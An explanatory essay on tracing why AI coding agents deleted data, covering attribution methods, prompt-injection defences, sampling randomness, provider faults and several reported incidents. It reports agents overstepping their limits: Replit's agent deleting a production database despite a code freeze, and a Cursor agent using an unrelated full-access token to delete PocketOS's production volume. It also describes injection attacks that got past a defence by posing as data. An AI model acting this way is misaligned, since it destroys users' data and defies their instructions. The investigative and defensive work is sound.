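AgentSentry finds the text to remove through the audit question, which is whether anything in the tool results is meant to control the agent. Replacing the user's request makes both actions disappear, so that comparison alone would make the user look responsible for reading the email too. The two actions differ only when AgentSentry keeps the request and removes the planted instruction. The lunch event then remains but the agent no longer reads the email, which is good evidence that the planted text was necessary for reading it.

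AgentSentry blocked all 949 AgentDojo attacks with each of three models, and it intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. In a test where the planted text had to work over longer stretches, for instance through the agent's stored memory, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

AgentSentry counts an action as reproduced only if the tool and every detail of the call match, and its reported experiments normally used one replay per condition. This suits a model that responds the same way each time. If a command is as rare as the one in the invented example, a single replay would usually fail to reproduce it no matter which text the investigator removed, so text that had no influence would look necessary.

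Both systems also look for instructions, but text can cause an action without containing any. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry by presenting a false recipient as ordinary data. A coding agent might similarly read in an outdated project description that everything under `builds/` can be regenerated. A filter for instructions would leave that sentence in place because it is a claim. The deletion would still happen in the replay, and the user's request would appear to explain it.

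### Narrowing it down to a sentence

A developer's message may contain ten sentences, and a project's rules may run to several pages. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) search such material in two stages. They first reveal the trace to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a tool result or one of the agent's own actions. After adding each component, they calculate the log-probability of the action they want to explain. The component's score is the resulting increase in that log-probability.

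They then score each sentence in the high-scoring components by adding two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when that sentence is removed, as in leave-one-out attribution. "Hold" compares the action's log-probability given the sentence alone with its log-probability given the whole context up to that point. A sentence therefore scores well if the action depends on it and if it is almost enough to produce the action by itself.

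In one of their traces, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method attributed the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. A reader who looked only at the request about the chair would have missed the earlier message's influence.

The evidence for the method is thin. Qian and colleagues constructed eight traces with a single model. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. The sentence the method ranked highest was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out alone. These figures measure agreement with human readers, so a method could score well by reproducing mistakes the readers share about what influences a language model's actions.

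A single command can also need more than one explanation. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the user's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used. Their method therefore takes both the trace and a question, such as "Which policy governed this action?"

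For each question, a program writes an alternative action that lacks the relevant feature. It gives a small open model the trace and a choice between the recorded action and the alternative. The program then calculates how much a tiny change in each token of the trace would shift the model's preference, giving extra weight to tokens close in meaning to the question. It adds up the results for each step and ranks the steps by their totals. The program does this separately with three small models. If the top-ranked steps differ, another language model chooses among the leading candidates.

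On 1,041 test questions, this method found the annotated source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model, which read the trace and answered directly. Leave-one-out scores from the small models ranked the right step first in only 32% to 45% of cases, although for one of the three models they did better than the new method's own ranking. Liu and colleagues describe their results as the visible basis of an action in the trace, not the causes inside the model that acted.

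In the invented example, the developer's message clearly explains why the agent deleted anything at all. But there may be nothing in the text that explains why it used `builds/*/*` rather than `builds/*`, because the same context could have led to either command. The method would still produce a source for that choice, because a ranking always has something at the top.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 1,300 labelled, longer traces. A language model helped with the labels, and people reviewed them. The primary cause may be the user's instruction when the agent completes a task, or planted text in a tool result when it does something unsafe. Some causes are close to the action and others are many steps earlier. Two simple methods, leave-one-out and adding components in order, performed very differently across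 these settings.

The labelling rule required exactly one primary cause for every trace in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues argue that an unordered list of causes would have made the labels ambiguous and inconsistent. For some traces, they also record other contributing steps as a chain. But because of the rule, the benchmark can't show how often an action has two equally important causes, or none that stands out.

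### Where the scores mislead

Overdetermination causes trouble for these scores, as it does for the but-for test. In the invented variation with the unconditional rule, the project rule and the developer's message both call for the deletion. Suppose that the destructive command has a probability of 0.9 with either text or both, and 0.001 with neither. The methods then give these scores:

| Method | Rule | Message |
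|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 |
| Add in order, rule first | 6.8 | 0 |
| Average over both orders | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Leave-one-out shows no influence for either text, although removing both would cut the probability by a factor of 900. Adding components in order gives all the credit to whichever text comes first, and that order may only reflect how the harness arranges its input. Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, which treats the two texts alike, but a text can receive credit even if removing it alone would have changed nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss effects that appear only when several texts change together, and suggest scoring groups of texts. An investigator who suspects two instructions should at least remove both together and check the result.

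Removing text can also leave a context unlike anything the model would normally receive. If the developer's message is removed but the agent's reply to it stays, the probability the model assigns to the next command partly reflects the oddity of a reply with no message before it. The "hold" score removes even more context, since it measures how probable a tool call is after one isolated sentence. Replacing the message with one of similar length and style avoids most of this problem, provided the two differ only in the feature under investigation.

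Keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed can also hide the wording's influence. Suppose the developer's wording led the agent to put the deletion into a plan, which it carried out ten steps later. If the investigator changes the wording but leaves the plan in place, the model will probably still follow the plan, and the wording will seem to have had no influence, because the score covers only its direct influence on the last step. CausalArmor's results suggest the same effect. When Kim and colleagues cleaned the tool results but left the agent's reasoning in the context, the success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. An investigator can capture the wording's influence on earlier decisions by repeating the comparison at the step where the agent made the plan, or by rerunning everything from the prompt onwards.

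Even an accurate score measures only how much the developer's wording influenced the command. Given the same context, the wording would have the same score for `rm -rf builds/*/*` on a machine without the link to `/srv/customers`, where no customer data would be lost. To attribute the loss to the wording, the investigator also has to establish what the command did on the machine where it ran.

### Instructions that forbid the action

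A prohibition can be the last instruction an agent receives before it deletes something, without having helped cause the deletion. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a "code freeze". He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

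The natural contrast for the freeze is the same context without it. If the freeze worked at all, it made a deletion less likely, so its score is negative. With the invented rates, a freeze that cut the probability from 6% to 1% would score −1.8. If a deletion still happens, it falls within the remaining 1%, and the freeze failed to prevent it but did not cause it. The score is zero if the agent ignored the freeze completely or if compaction had already removed it from the context.

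A prohibition can also have a positive score, because "Do not touch `/srv/customers`" tells the agent about a directory it might never have found by itself. An investigator who argues that a prohibition backfired has to measure this effect or show in the trace how the agent came to use the information. The agent's disobedience alone doesn't support the argument.

The data would have survived if the agent had obeyed the freeze, and people who blame a failed freeze may mean this. But this claim compares what the agent did with obeying, so it describes the agent's behaviour without explaining why it issued the command. The command must have come from other text in the context, the model's own tendencies or chance. The agent also needed access to the production database. To address that access, Masad announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from production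 ones.

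## Randomness in the model's choice

In the invented example, the agent issues `rm -rf builds/*/*` in 6% of the runs that start from the developer's original message. Those runs all begin with the same context, so the message alone can't explain why the data survive in one run and not in another. Most of the variation comes from sampling, which is deliberate. Rounding in the server's arithmetic adds some more. The company running the model may also change its setup over days or weeks, which can change the 6% figure.

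### From probabilities to a command

Both plausible commands begin with `rm -rf builds/*`. Suppose the model then gives a probability of 0.94 to a token that ends the command and 0.06 to a slash. The system draws one of them at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it draws the slash, a second asterisk almost always follows, and the harness runs the command that deletes the customer data.

A setting called temperature changes these odds. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the slash's probability falls from 6% to 0.06² / (0.06² + 0.94²), or about 0.4%. At 0, the system always takes the most probable token, so the slash never appears.

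Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude samples only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The slash would remain available at either of those thresholds, but a threshold of 0.9 would exclude it because the other token alone has a probability of 0.94.

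An investigator therefore needs the settings that applied during the incident. Someone who reran the invented incident at temperature 0 to remove the randomness would see the data survive nearly every time. They might conclude that the message was harmless, although the agent loses the data in 6% of runs at the original settings.

### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, identical requests can produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports the results of sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

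The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model adds many numbers to compute each probability. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in a sum can change which one is more probable. From then on the context contains a different token, and the replies can differ even more.

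Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying order of addition to changes in batch size, rather than to parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times, as many engineers had assumed. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same results. An agent's choice between two nearly tied commands can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server, and by the but-for test their requests would be among the causes of a deletion.

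The lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. However, a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions of the fix.

Two widely used open-source programs for serving models now offer this as an option:

- **SGLang.** LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) counted the distinct outputs in 50 trials of several tests. In normal mode there were as many as 18, and in deterministic mode there was always one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average with two of the three versions tested. According to SGLang's current documentation, it is off by default.
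- **vLLM.** vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode that operators have to switch on and that is still in beta. Its developers have checked it on a list of open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

Speed helps explain why these modes are optional. Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that calculations of this kind slow down all of a server's work, even when little of it needs to be repeatable. An investigator with the right model and settings could still get different text on a machine with fewer processors. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses the differences that arise when engineers split the same model across a different number of processors.

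Most people who investigate a deletion don't control the server that runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a small test of this situation. They sent three requests to a model on another company's servers, at temperature 1 and with a fixed seed, which is the number that determines a generator's sequence of random numbers. They then sent the same requests again, and none of the four pairs of replies matched. On a serving path that they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly.

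Four pairs are too few to estimate how often the hosted model fails to reproduce a reply. A service that reproduced half of its replies would still miss four times in a row about 6% of the time. The test also doesn't show why the replies differed, since the service may have ignored the seed. But it does show that sending a seed to a hosted model doesn't guarantee the same reply. Differences also multiply over a run. Of 56 calls that Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated, 52 came after the run had departed from the original, so there was nothing to compare them with.

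### Changes on the provider's side

Everything so far assumes that the server computes the model's probabilities correctly, apart from rounding. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic made that assumption false for some requests.

One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer contexts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but after a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same session tended to go to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others.

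Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English reply or obvious syntax errors in code. The developer Simon Willison quotes a notice about 56.5 hours of degraded service in late August, in which Anthropic warned of malformed responses and problems with tool calls in Claude Code.

The remaining fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. In the invented example, if the server discarded the token that ends the command after `rm -rf builds/*`, the slash would be almost the only option left, so a rare accident could become nearly certain. Anthropic confirmed the fault for one small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. Engineers struggled to reproduce it because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending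 on the batch size and even on whether their debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's postmortem doesn't connect any of these faults with deleted data. But a trace would look the same whether the model had given the destructive command a probability of 6% or a fault had put the command in the output.

A provider can also change an agent's behaviour without touching the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026:

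- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code asked of the model, from high to medium. It reversed this after about five weeks.
- A bug removed the agent's earlier reasoning from the context. It affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and after that it removed the reasoning again on every turn. The agent carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions.
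- Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

Anthropic's API, which developers use to call the models directly, was unaffected. An investigator who reran an incident from those weeks through the API, without the same version of Claude Code, would have missed all three changes.

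InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, in an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, found a shift from researching first to editing first. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. Such a shift could affect deletions, because in the invented example an agent that edits before it researches would be less likely to notice that `data` is a link.

So a deletion rate is specific to the model, how it is served, and the version of the harness. If the provider withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer measure the rate, though anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it.

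### Estimating a deletion rate

Even when nothing changes between runs, a count of losses gives only an approximate rate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small counts. For x losses in n runs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

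The invented counts give these intervals:

| Message | Losses in 200 runs | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Narrower wording | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

An interval for the ratio between the two rates is a better test of whether the wordings differ in risk than whether their separate intervals overlap. The separate intervals overlap slightly, but the true rates would be equal only if chance had skewed both halves of the experiment at once. A standard approximation puts the original wording at between 1.4 and 26 times as likely to lose the data as the narrower one. The results therefore support a real difference but leave its size very uncertain.

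This uncertainty also affects the estimate for a single case. The lower bound of 0.83 on the probability of necessity assumed that the rates were exactly 6% and 1%. Given the range for the ratio, the bound could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.96. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would narrow the bound's range to between 0.73 and 0.90.

A prompt that sometimes leads to data loss may produce none in a test. Suppose the narrower wording had produced no losses in 200 runs. If its true loss rate were 1.5%, this result would still occur about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates up to roughly 1.5%. At that rate, a team that ran the agent 1,000 times a week would lose data about 15 times a week. As a rule of thumb, when there are no losses in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

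These formulas also assume that the runs are independent and that each wording has a constant rate. An investigator who tested the original wording on Monday and the narrower one on Tuesday could mistake the effect of an overnight update for an effect of the wording. Alternating the two wordings protects against this. It is also safer to start a new session for each run, because some faults, like the misrouting at Anthropic, persist through a session.

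### Why chance doesn't compete with the prompt

The developer's message is harmless 94% of the time, but that doesn't clear it of responsibility for the loss. On average, six in 100 runs with the original wording end in a loss, compared with one in 100 with the narrower wording. Chance determines which runs those are, but the original wording made a loss six times as likely.

Every loss in the invented example therefore involves both the prompt's wording and the random draw, so evidence that the draw was random doesn't make the prompt any less a cause.

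"Bad luck" is a better explanation when the wording doesn't change the odds. If the narrower message also led to a loss in 6% of runs, the developer could fairly say that a more careful request would have carried the same risk. Evidence against the wording comes from a difference between the two rates, however high or low they are. If the agent destroyed the data in 90% of runs under both messages, luck would have played little part, but there would still be no sign that the wording was at fault.

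Chance and the prompt are also harder to separate when the agent takes several steps. In a variation on the invented example, suppose the agent lists the directory in detail in 40% of runs, notices the link and never harms the data. In the other 60% it doesn't look, and it then issues the destructive command one time in ten, so the overall rate is again 6%. A different message could lower that rate by making the agent more likely to look, even if it didn't change what the agent does when it hasn't looked. An investigator who examined only the final step would miss the message's effect, as they would if the agent had planned the deletion at an earlier step.

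### Keeping the random draws fixed

The two rates don't show whether the ticket drawn in the actual run would also have meant a loss with the narrower wording. Real software does have a rule for turning random numbers into tokens, so it might seem possible to look up the answer. The Gumbel-max method is one such rule:

1. For each option i, the system generates a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, g_i = −ln(−ln u_i).
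2. It adds the noise to the logarithm of the option's probability.
3. It chooses the option with the highest total.

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes each option's chance of being chosen equal to its probability. An investigator can ask what would have happened with another prompt by keeping the noise from the original draw, replacing the original probabilities with those the model computes for the new prompt, and checking which option is chosen.

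We can try this on the invented example by treating each whole command as one option. The narrower message names the two folders, so suppose that the agent usually names them as well:

| Command | Original wording | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf builds/*` | 94% | 4% |
| `rm -rf builds/*/*` | 6% | 1% |
| `rm -rf builds/v1 builds/v2` | 0% | 95% |

The data is lost under both wordings only if the noise raises the destructive command's score above every alternative's each time. For each alternative, the noise therefore has to overcome the larger of the two ratios between its probability and the destructive command's. The first command is 15.7 times as probable as the destructive one under the original wording and 4 times as probable under the narrower one, so its larger ratio is 15.7. For the command that names the folders, the larger ratio is 95. With Gumbel noise, the chance of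 a loss under both wordings is 1 / (1 + 15.7 + 95), or 0.9%. Under the original wording, 6% of runs end in a loss, and the narrower wording would have prevented 5.1 of those 6 percentage points. The probability of necessity is therefore 5.1 / 6, or 0.85.

Another common rule uses a single random number between 0 and 1. It lays the options end to end, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one the number falls on. In the table's order, the destructive command occupies 0.94 to 1 under the original wording. Under the narrower wording, the command that names the folders occupies that whole range, so the narrower wording would have prevented every loss. But if the destructive command came first in the list, it would occupy 0 to 0.06 under the original wording and 0 to 0.01 under the narrower one, so one loss in six would have happened anyway.

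| Rule for using the random numbers | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| One number, destructive command first in the list | 0.83 |
| Gumbel noise for each command | 0.85 |
| One number, commands in the order of the table | 1 |

All three rules produce the same two deletion rates but give different answers about the single case. Two of the rules differ only in the order of a list.

One argument for preferring Gumbel noise is that it never switches from one option to another unless the second has become more probable relative to the first. In the example, the narrower wording makes `rm -rf builds/*` less probable relative to the destructive command, so Gumbel noise never replaces a loss with `rm -rf builds/*`. The single-number rule with the destructive command first does so in four of every six losses, which seems arbitrary. But this is a judgement about which imagined outcomes are reasonable,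 and counting real outcomes can't test it.

An investigator who controls the server may not need to assume how tokens are drawn, because the rule is in the software. LMSYS explains that SGLang can draw tokens with Gumbel noise computed from a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token. With the recorded seed, an investigator could change the message and see what this server would have produced.

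That answer would be less informative than it sounds, partly because the later choices in the two runs are no longer the same once one token differs. If the noise also depends on a token's position in the context, adding a few words to the message changes all the noise. The answer for the same incident might also be the opposite on a second server that has the same model and probabilities but uses a different sampling rule. This is acceptable if causation depends on the details of the actual mechanism. On Lewis's view, a cause makes its effect much more likely, so these details are irrelevant to whether the wording was a cause.

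The choice of rule hardly matters for the invented incident, because every rule gives a probability of necessity of at least 0.83. When the rates are as close as 6% and 5%, a single figure would mostly reflect the assumption about noise, so it is more honest to report the whole range between the bounds.

Using fixed noise to measure the rates is less contentious. If each run with the original wording shares its noise with a run using the narrower wording, some of the random variation affects both runs and cancels out when they are compared. With Gumbel noise and the probabilities in the table, an investigator would need about a quarter fewer runs to measure the difference between the rates equally well. This reduction would shrink in a long session as the paired runs diverge.

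## Tool behaviour and the state of the environment

In the invented example, sampling can no longer affect the customer data once the model has issued `rm -rf builds/*/*`. The loss then depends on how the shell and `rm` handle the command, and on which files and links it reaches. An investigator can examine both without running the model. The command usually gives the same result each time, so a few runs can answer questions that would take hundreds of runs with the model.

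### How much the command specifies

Some commands are dangerous almost anywhere. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in which `~/` stands for the user's home directory. Every Mac user has a home directory, so the damage did not depend on anything unusual in the environment.

Other commands do different things depending on the environment. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, Codex was running with full access and without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach. The model tried to set `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the home directory's path, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. A command such as `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes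 temporary files if that change is in force and the user's own files if it isn't, so the command's text alone doesn't show which files it deleted.

The command `terraform destroy` doesn't have to name a target, because Terraform reads the list of things to delete from a file. When a command specifies less, an investigator has to learn more about the tool and the environment before saying what the command did.

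### PocketOS and the access token

The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April 2026. Secondary reports differ on how much the company lost, so the accounts of the two companies involved are better evidence. PocketOS's founder gave his in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they describe this chain:

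1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is a copy of the service for testing.
2. The agent met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage.
3. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
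4. Using the token, the agent sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request for a volume that held production data, meaning the data of the live service.
5. The API deleted the volume at once and asked for no confirmation. Railway's dashboard, where people manage their services by hand, delayed the same deletion for 48 hours.

The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reported that Railway had wiped the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the request only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the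 data. The outcome to explain is therefore an outage with days of missing records, rather than a permanent loss.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane complained that they could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some for a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token in this incident was enough to delete a production volume.

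A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API, which Railway has since added, would have been the surest single change, because Crane could have undone the deletion even if the agent had sent exactly the same request. The request would have failed if the token had worked only in staging, or if there had been no token on the machine. But the agent would then have received an error and chosen another action, so neither of these changes would have guaranteed that the data survived.

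The role of the prompt remains unclear. According to both accounts, nobody asked the agent to delete the database, but neither includes the wording of the original task, so nobody can compare it with another wording.

### Grigorev and the state file

Fortune (2026) blamed another loss on an error in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from disposable duplicates. Alexey Grigorev, who owned the data, gives a longer account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He writes that the setup mistake led to a cleanup, which became destructive only when a missing file turned up.

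Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' work. He managed its servers and database with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a "state file", which is part of the environment state.

In February 2026, Grigorev added a second project to the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate. He was working on a new computer and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them again. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the software company Rootly, Grigorev recalls that Terraform's plan was to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, and Terraform created some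 duplicates before he could stop it.

He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he packed the Terraform folder from the old computer into an archive, copied it across and pointed the agent to it, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through Terraform would be simpler than deleting them one by one. The effect of those two words depended on which state file was in the folder:

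| State file in the folder | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|
| None, as on the new computer at first | Nothing |
| The file listing the new duplicates | The duplicates |
| The file from the old computer | The live course platform |

The command deleted the live database and the servers and network around it. The automated backups disappeared too. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

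The data would have survived if the old state file had been on the new computer from the start, because Terraform would not have created duplicates and there would have been nothing to clean up. It would also have survived if the file had never arrived, or if the agent had unpacked it into a different folder. The file's initial absence and its later arrival therefore both help explain the loss, but Fortune's version includes only the absence.

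Some safeguards would have worked even with the wrong file in place. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, so a command like this fails unless someone removes the protection. A separate Terraform setup for the new project would have kept the live platform out of the cleanup. Terraform also normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for approval, but the timeline in Grigorev's post describes an "auto-approve" command.

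His two accounts differ slightly on whether he approved the command. In the post, he didn't stop the agent from running `terraform destroy`. The interview describes him as having approved it, although he also says there that he saw it and didn't stop it. If he typed "yes", the last prompt before the deletion was his agreement to the command, and the trace would seem to show a developer ordering the loss. But he thought he was agreeing to delete duplicates, and he didn't know that the state file had changed.

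### Junctions into live files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post, since deleted, is the only source for the incident. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. The details below are the developer's claims as the press repeated them, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

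The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the agent was to copy the relevant files, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The last involved replacing an old test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, and these pointed to the live files.

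The agent wrote its own Python script to remove the old copy. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but Windows treats junctions differently from symbolic links. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. Of the 55,550 files it removed, only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It also destroyed most of the local Git repository, which held the project's history, so the developer couldn't restore the files from there.

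The script would not have deleted the live files if the test copy had contained no junctions, if the script had checked for them, or if it had run under an account without permission to change the live files. A backup on another machine would have made the deleted files recoverable.

All 11 jobs included the instruction to leave the originals alone, and only the last job, which involved junctions, went wrong. This suggests that the environment was a cause, but the evidence is weak because the last job was also a different task. The instruction was not a cause of the loss unless it made the deletion more likely. The request to replace the test copy is a better candidate, since it was the reason for the cleanup.

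### Where the tool ends and the state begins

In these incidents, it can be hard to separate a tool's behaviour from the state of the environment. Crane wrote that PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as the data, which describes the state, while Abdelwahab wrote that the request triggered a "cascading delete", which describes the tool's behaviour. The two accounts differ on whether the backups survived, but either could explain why one request affected both the data and the backups. Similarly, an investigator can describe the token as a file on the machine or as a rule on Railway's server about what its holder may do.

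The software's version raises the same problem. Python's standard function for deleting a directory tree, `shutil.rmtree`, once followed junctions on Windows. By 2021 it treated them like symbolic links, as Sun noted in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*. The same call on the same folders could delete the live files under an old version but leave them intact under a newer one. How each version handles junctions is tool behaviour, but which version is installed is part of the machine's state.

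Functions within one version can also treat junctions differently. An entry on Python's bug tracker describes `os.unlink` as removing a junction without touching its contents, while `shutil.copytree` copies the files behind it. Both behaviours can be reasonable. In another discussion on the tracker, a contributor recommended treating junctions as links when deleting a directory tree, but added that a program that only reads through the tree may have good reason to follow them. Python's developers later added a separate test for junctions. A comment in the code they revised, shown in *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*, explains that junctions "in general" don't appear as regular links.

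The command can also be hard to separate from the tool. In the junction case, the agent wrote the script that did the deleting, so the script belongs with the command, and the tools are Python and Windows. If the trace shows only that the agent ran a Python file, the investigator also needs the contents of that file.

Under one workable convention, tool behaviour is whatever would be the same for everyone using that version of the tool, and state is whatever was particular to this environment at that moment. The distinction helps show who was at risk. Railway's immediate deletion put every customer who used the API at risk, whereas the token in an unrelated file was a risk only to PocketOS. But the convention doesn't affect whether something was a cause. "With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion" is equally true whether the delay counts as a change to the tool or to the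 state. An investigator should therefore state the exact change being considered, and can classify it later.

### Running the command without the model

An investigator can test the tool and the state directly by running the logged command again on a restored copy of the environment, without the model:

1. Restore the files, links, permissions, variables and software versions as they were just before the command ran. Replace any live service with a copy, so that the test can't destroy the real data.
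2. Run the exact command from the same directory and with the same user account. If the loss doesn't recur, either the copy is inaccurate or something else contributed.
3. Restore the copy, change one thing and run the command again. Repeat this for each part of the state that might have mattered.
4. Restore the original state and try a different command.

In the invented example, the results for the customer data would be:

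| Command | Original state | Link removed | Permission to delete the data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf builds/*/*` | Lost | Survive | Survive |
| `rm -rf builds/*` | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The top row shows that, given this command, the link and the permission were each necessary for the loss. The column for the original state shows that the command was necessary too. Attributing half of the loss to the link and half to the command would make no sense, because neither harms the customer data without the other.

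The test also does not rule out the developer's message as a cause. With the link in place, the original wording leads to a loss in 6% of runs and the narrower wording in 1%. Without the link, neither wording leads to a loss, even if the model still issues `rm -rf builds/*/*` just as often. The wording affects the customer data only on a machine with the link, but this incident happened on such a machine. The command could not have done this damage without the link, and the model might not have issued the command without the original wording.

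The state of the environment can overdetermine a loss, just as two instructions can. If the invented example had a second link in `builds/` that also pointed to `/srv/customers`, the investigator would have to remove both links at once to save the data.

The restored copy also has to match the moment when the command ran. If someone restored Grigorev's new computer to the start of the session, `terraform destroy` would delete nothing, because the old state file was not there yet. They might wrongly conclude that the command was harmless. For PocketOS, the relevant software was on Railway's servers, and Railway has since changed it. The same request today would schedule a deletion that the customer could undo, so an accurate test would need the old version of the API.

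Sometimes switching off the agent is enough to test whether it caused the damage. A developer reported that Claude Code kept resetting his project and destroying his uncommitted changes. In a Hacker News discussion of the report, one participant looked into it and guessed that the developer had set up a repeating prompt or a scheduled task. The developer eventually traced the resets to a tool he had built himself and left running on the same machine. Another participant pointed out that he could have switched Claude off for ten minutes to see whether the resets stopped.

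An agent's action can also lead to a loss when the trace contains no deletion command. spikelab's *claude code ate my repo* describes a project with hooks, which are scripts that run automatically after certain events. The agent edited one file, and a hook added it to Git's index, the list of files for the next saved version. The index had gone missing, so Git created a new one containing only that file. A second hook then saved the new version. Git compared it with the previous version, which had 876 files, and recorded 875 of them as deleted, although both hooks had worked as designed. To reproduce this, an investigator would have to repeat the edit with the hooks running and the index missing, then again with the index intact.

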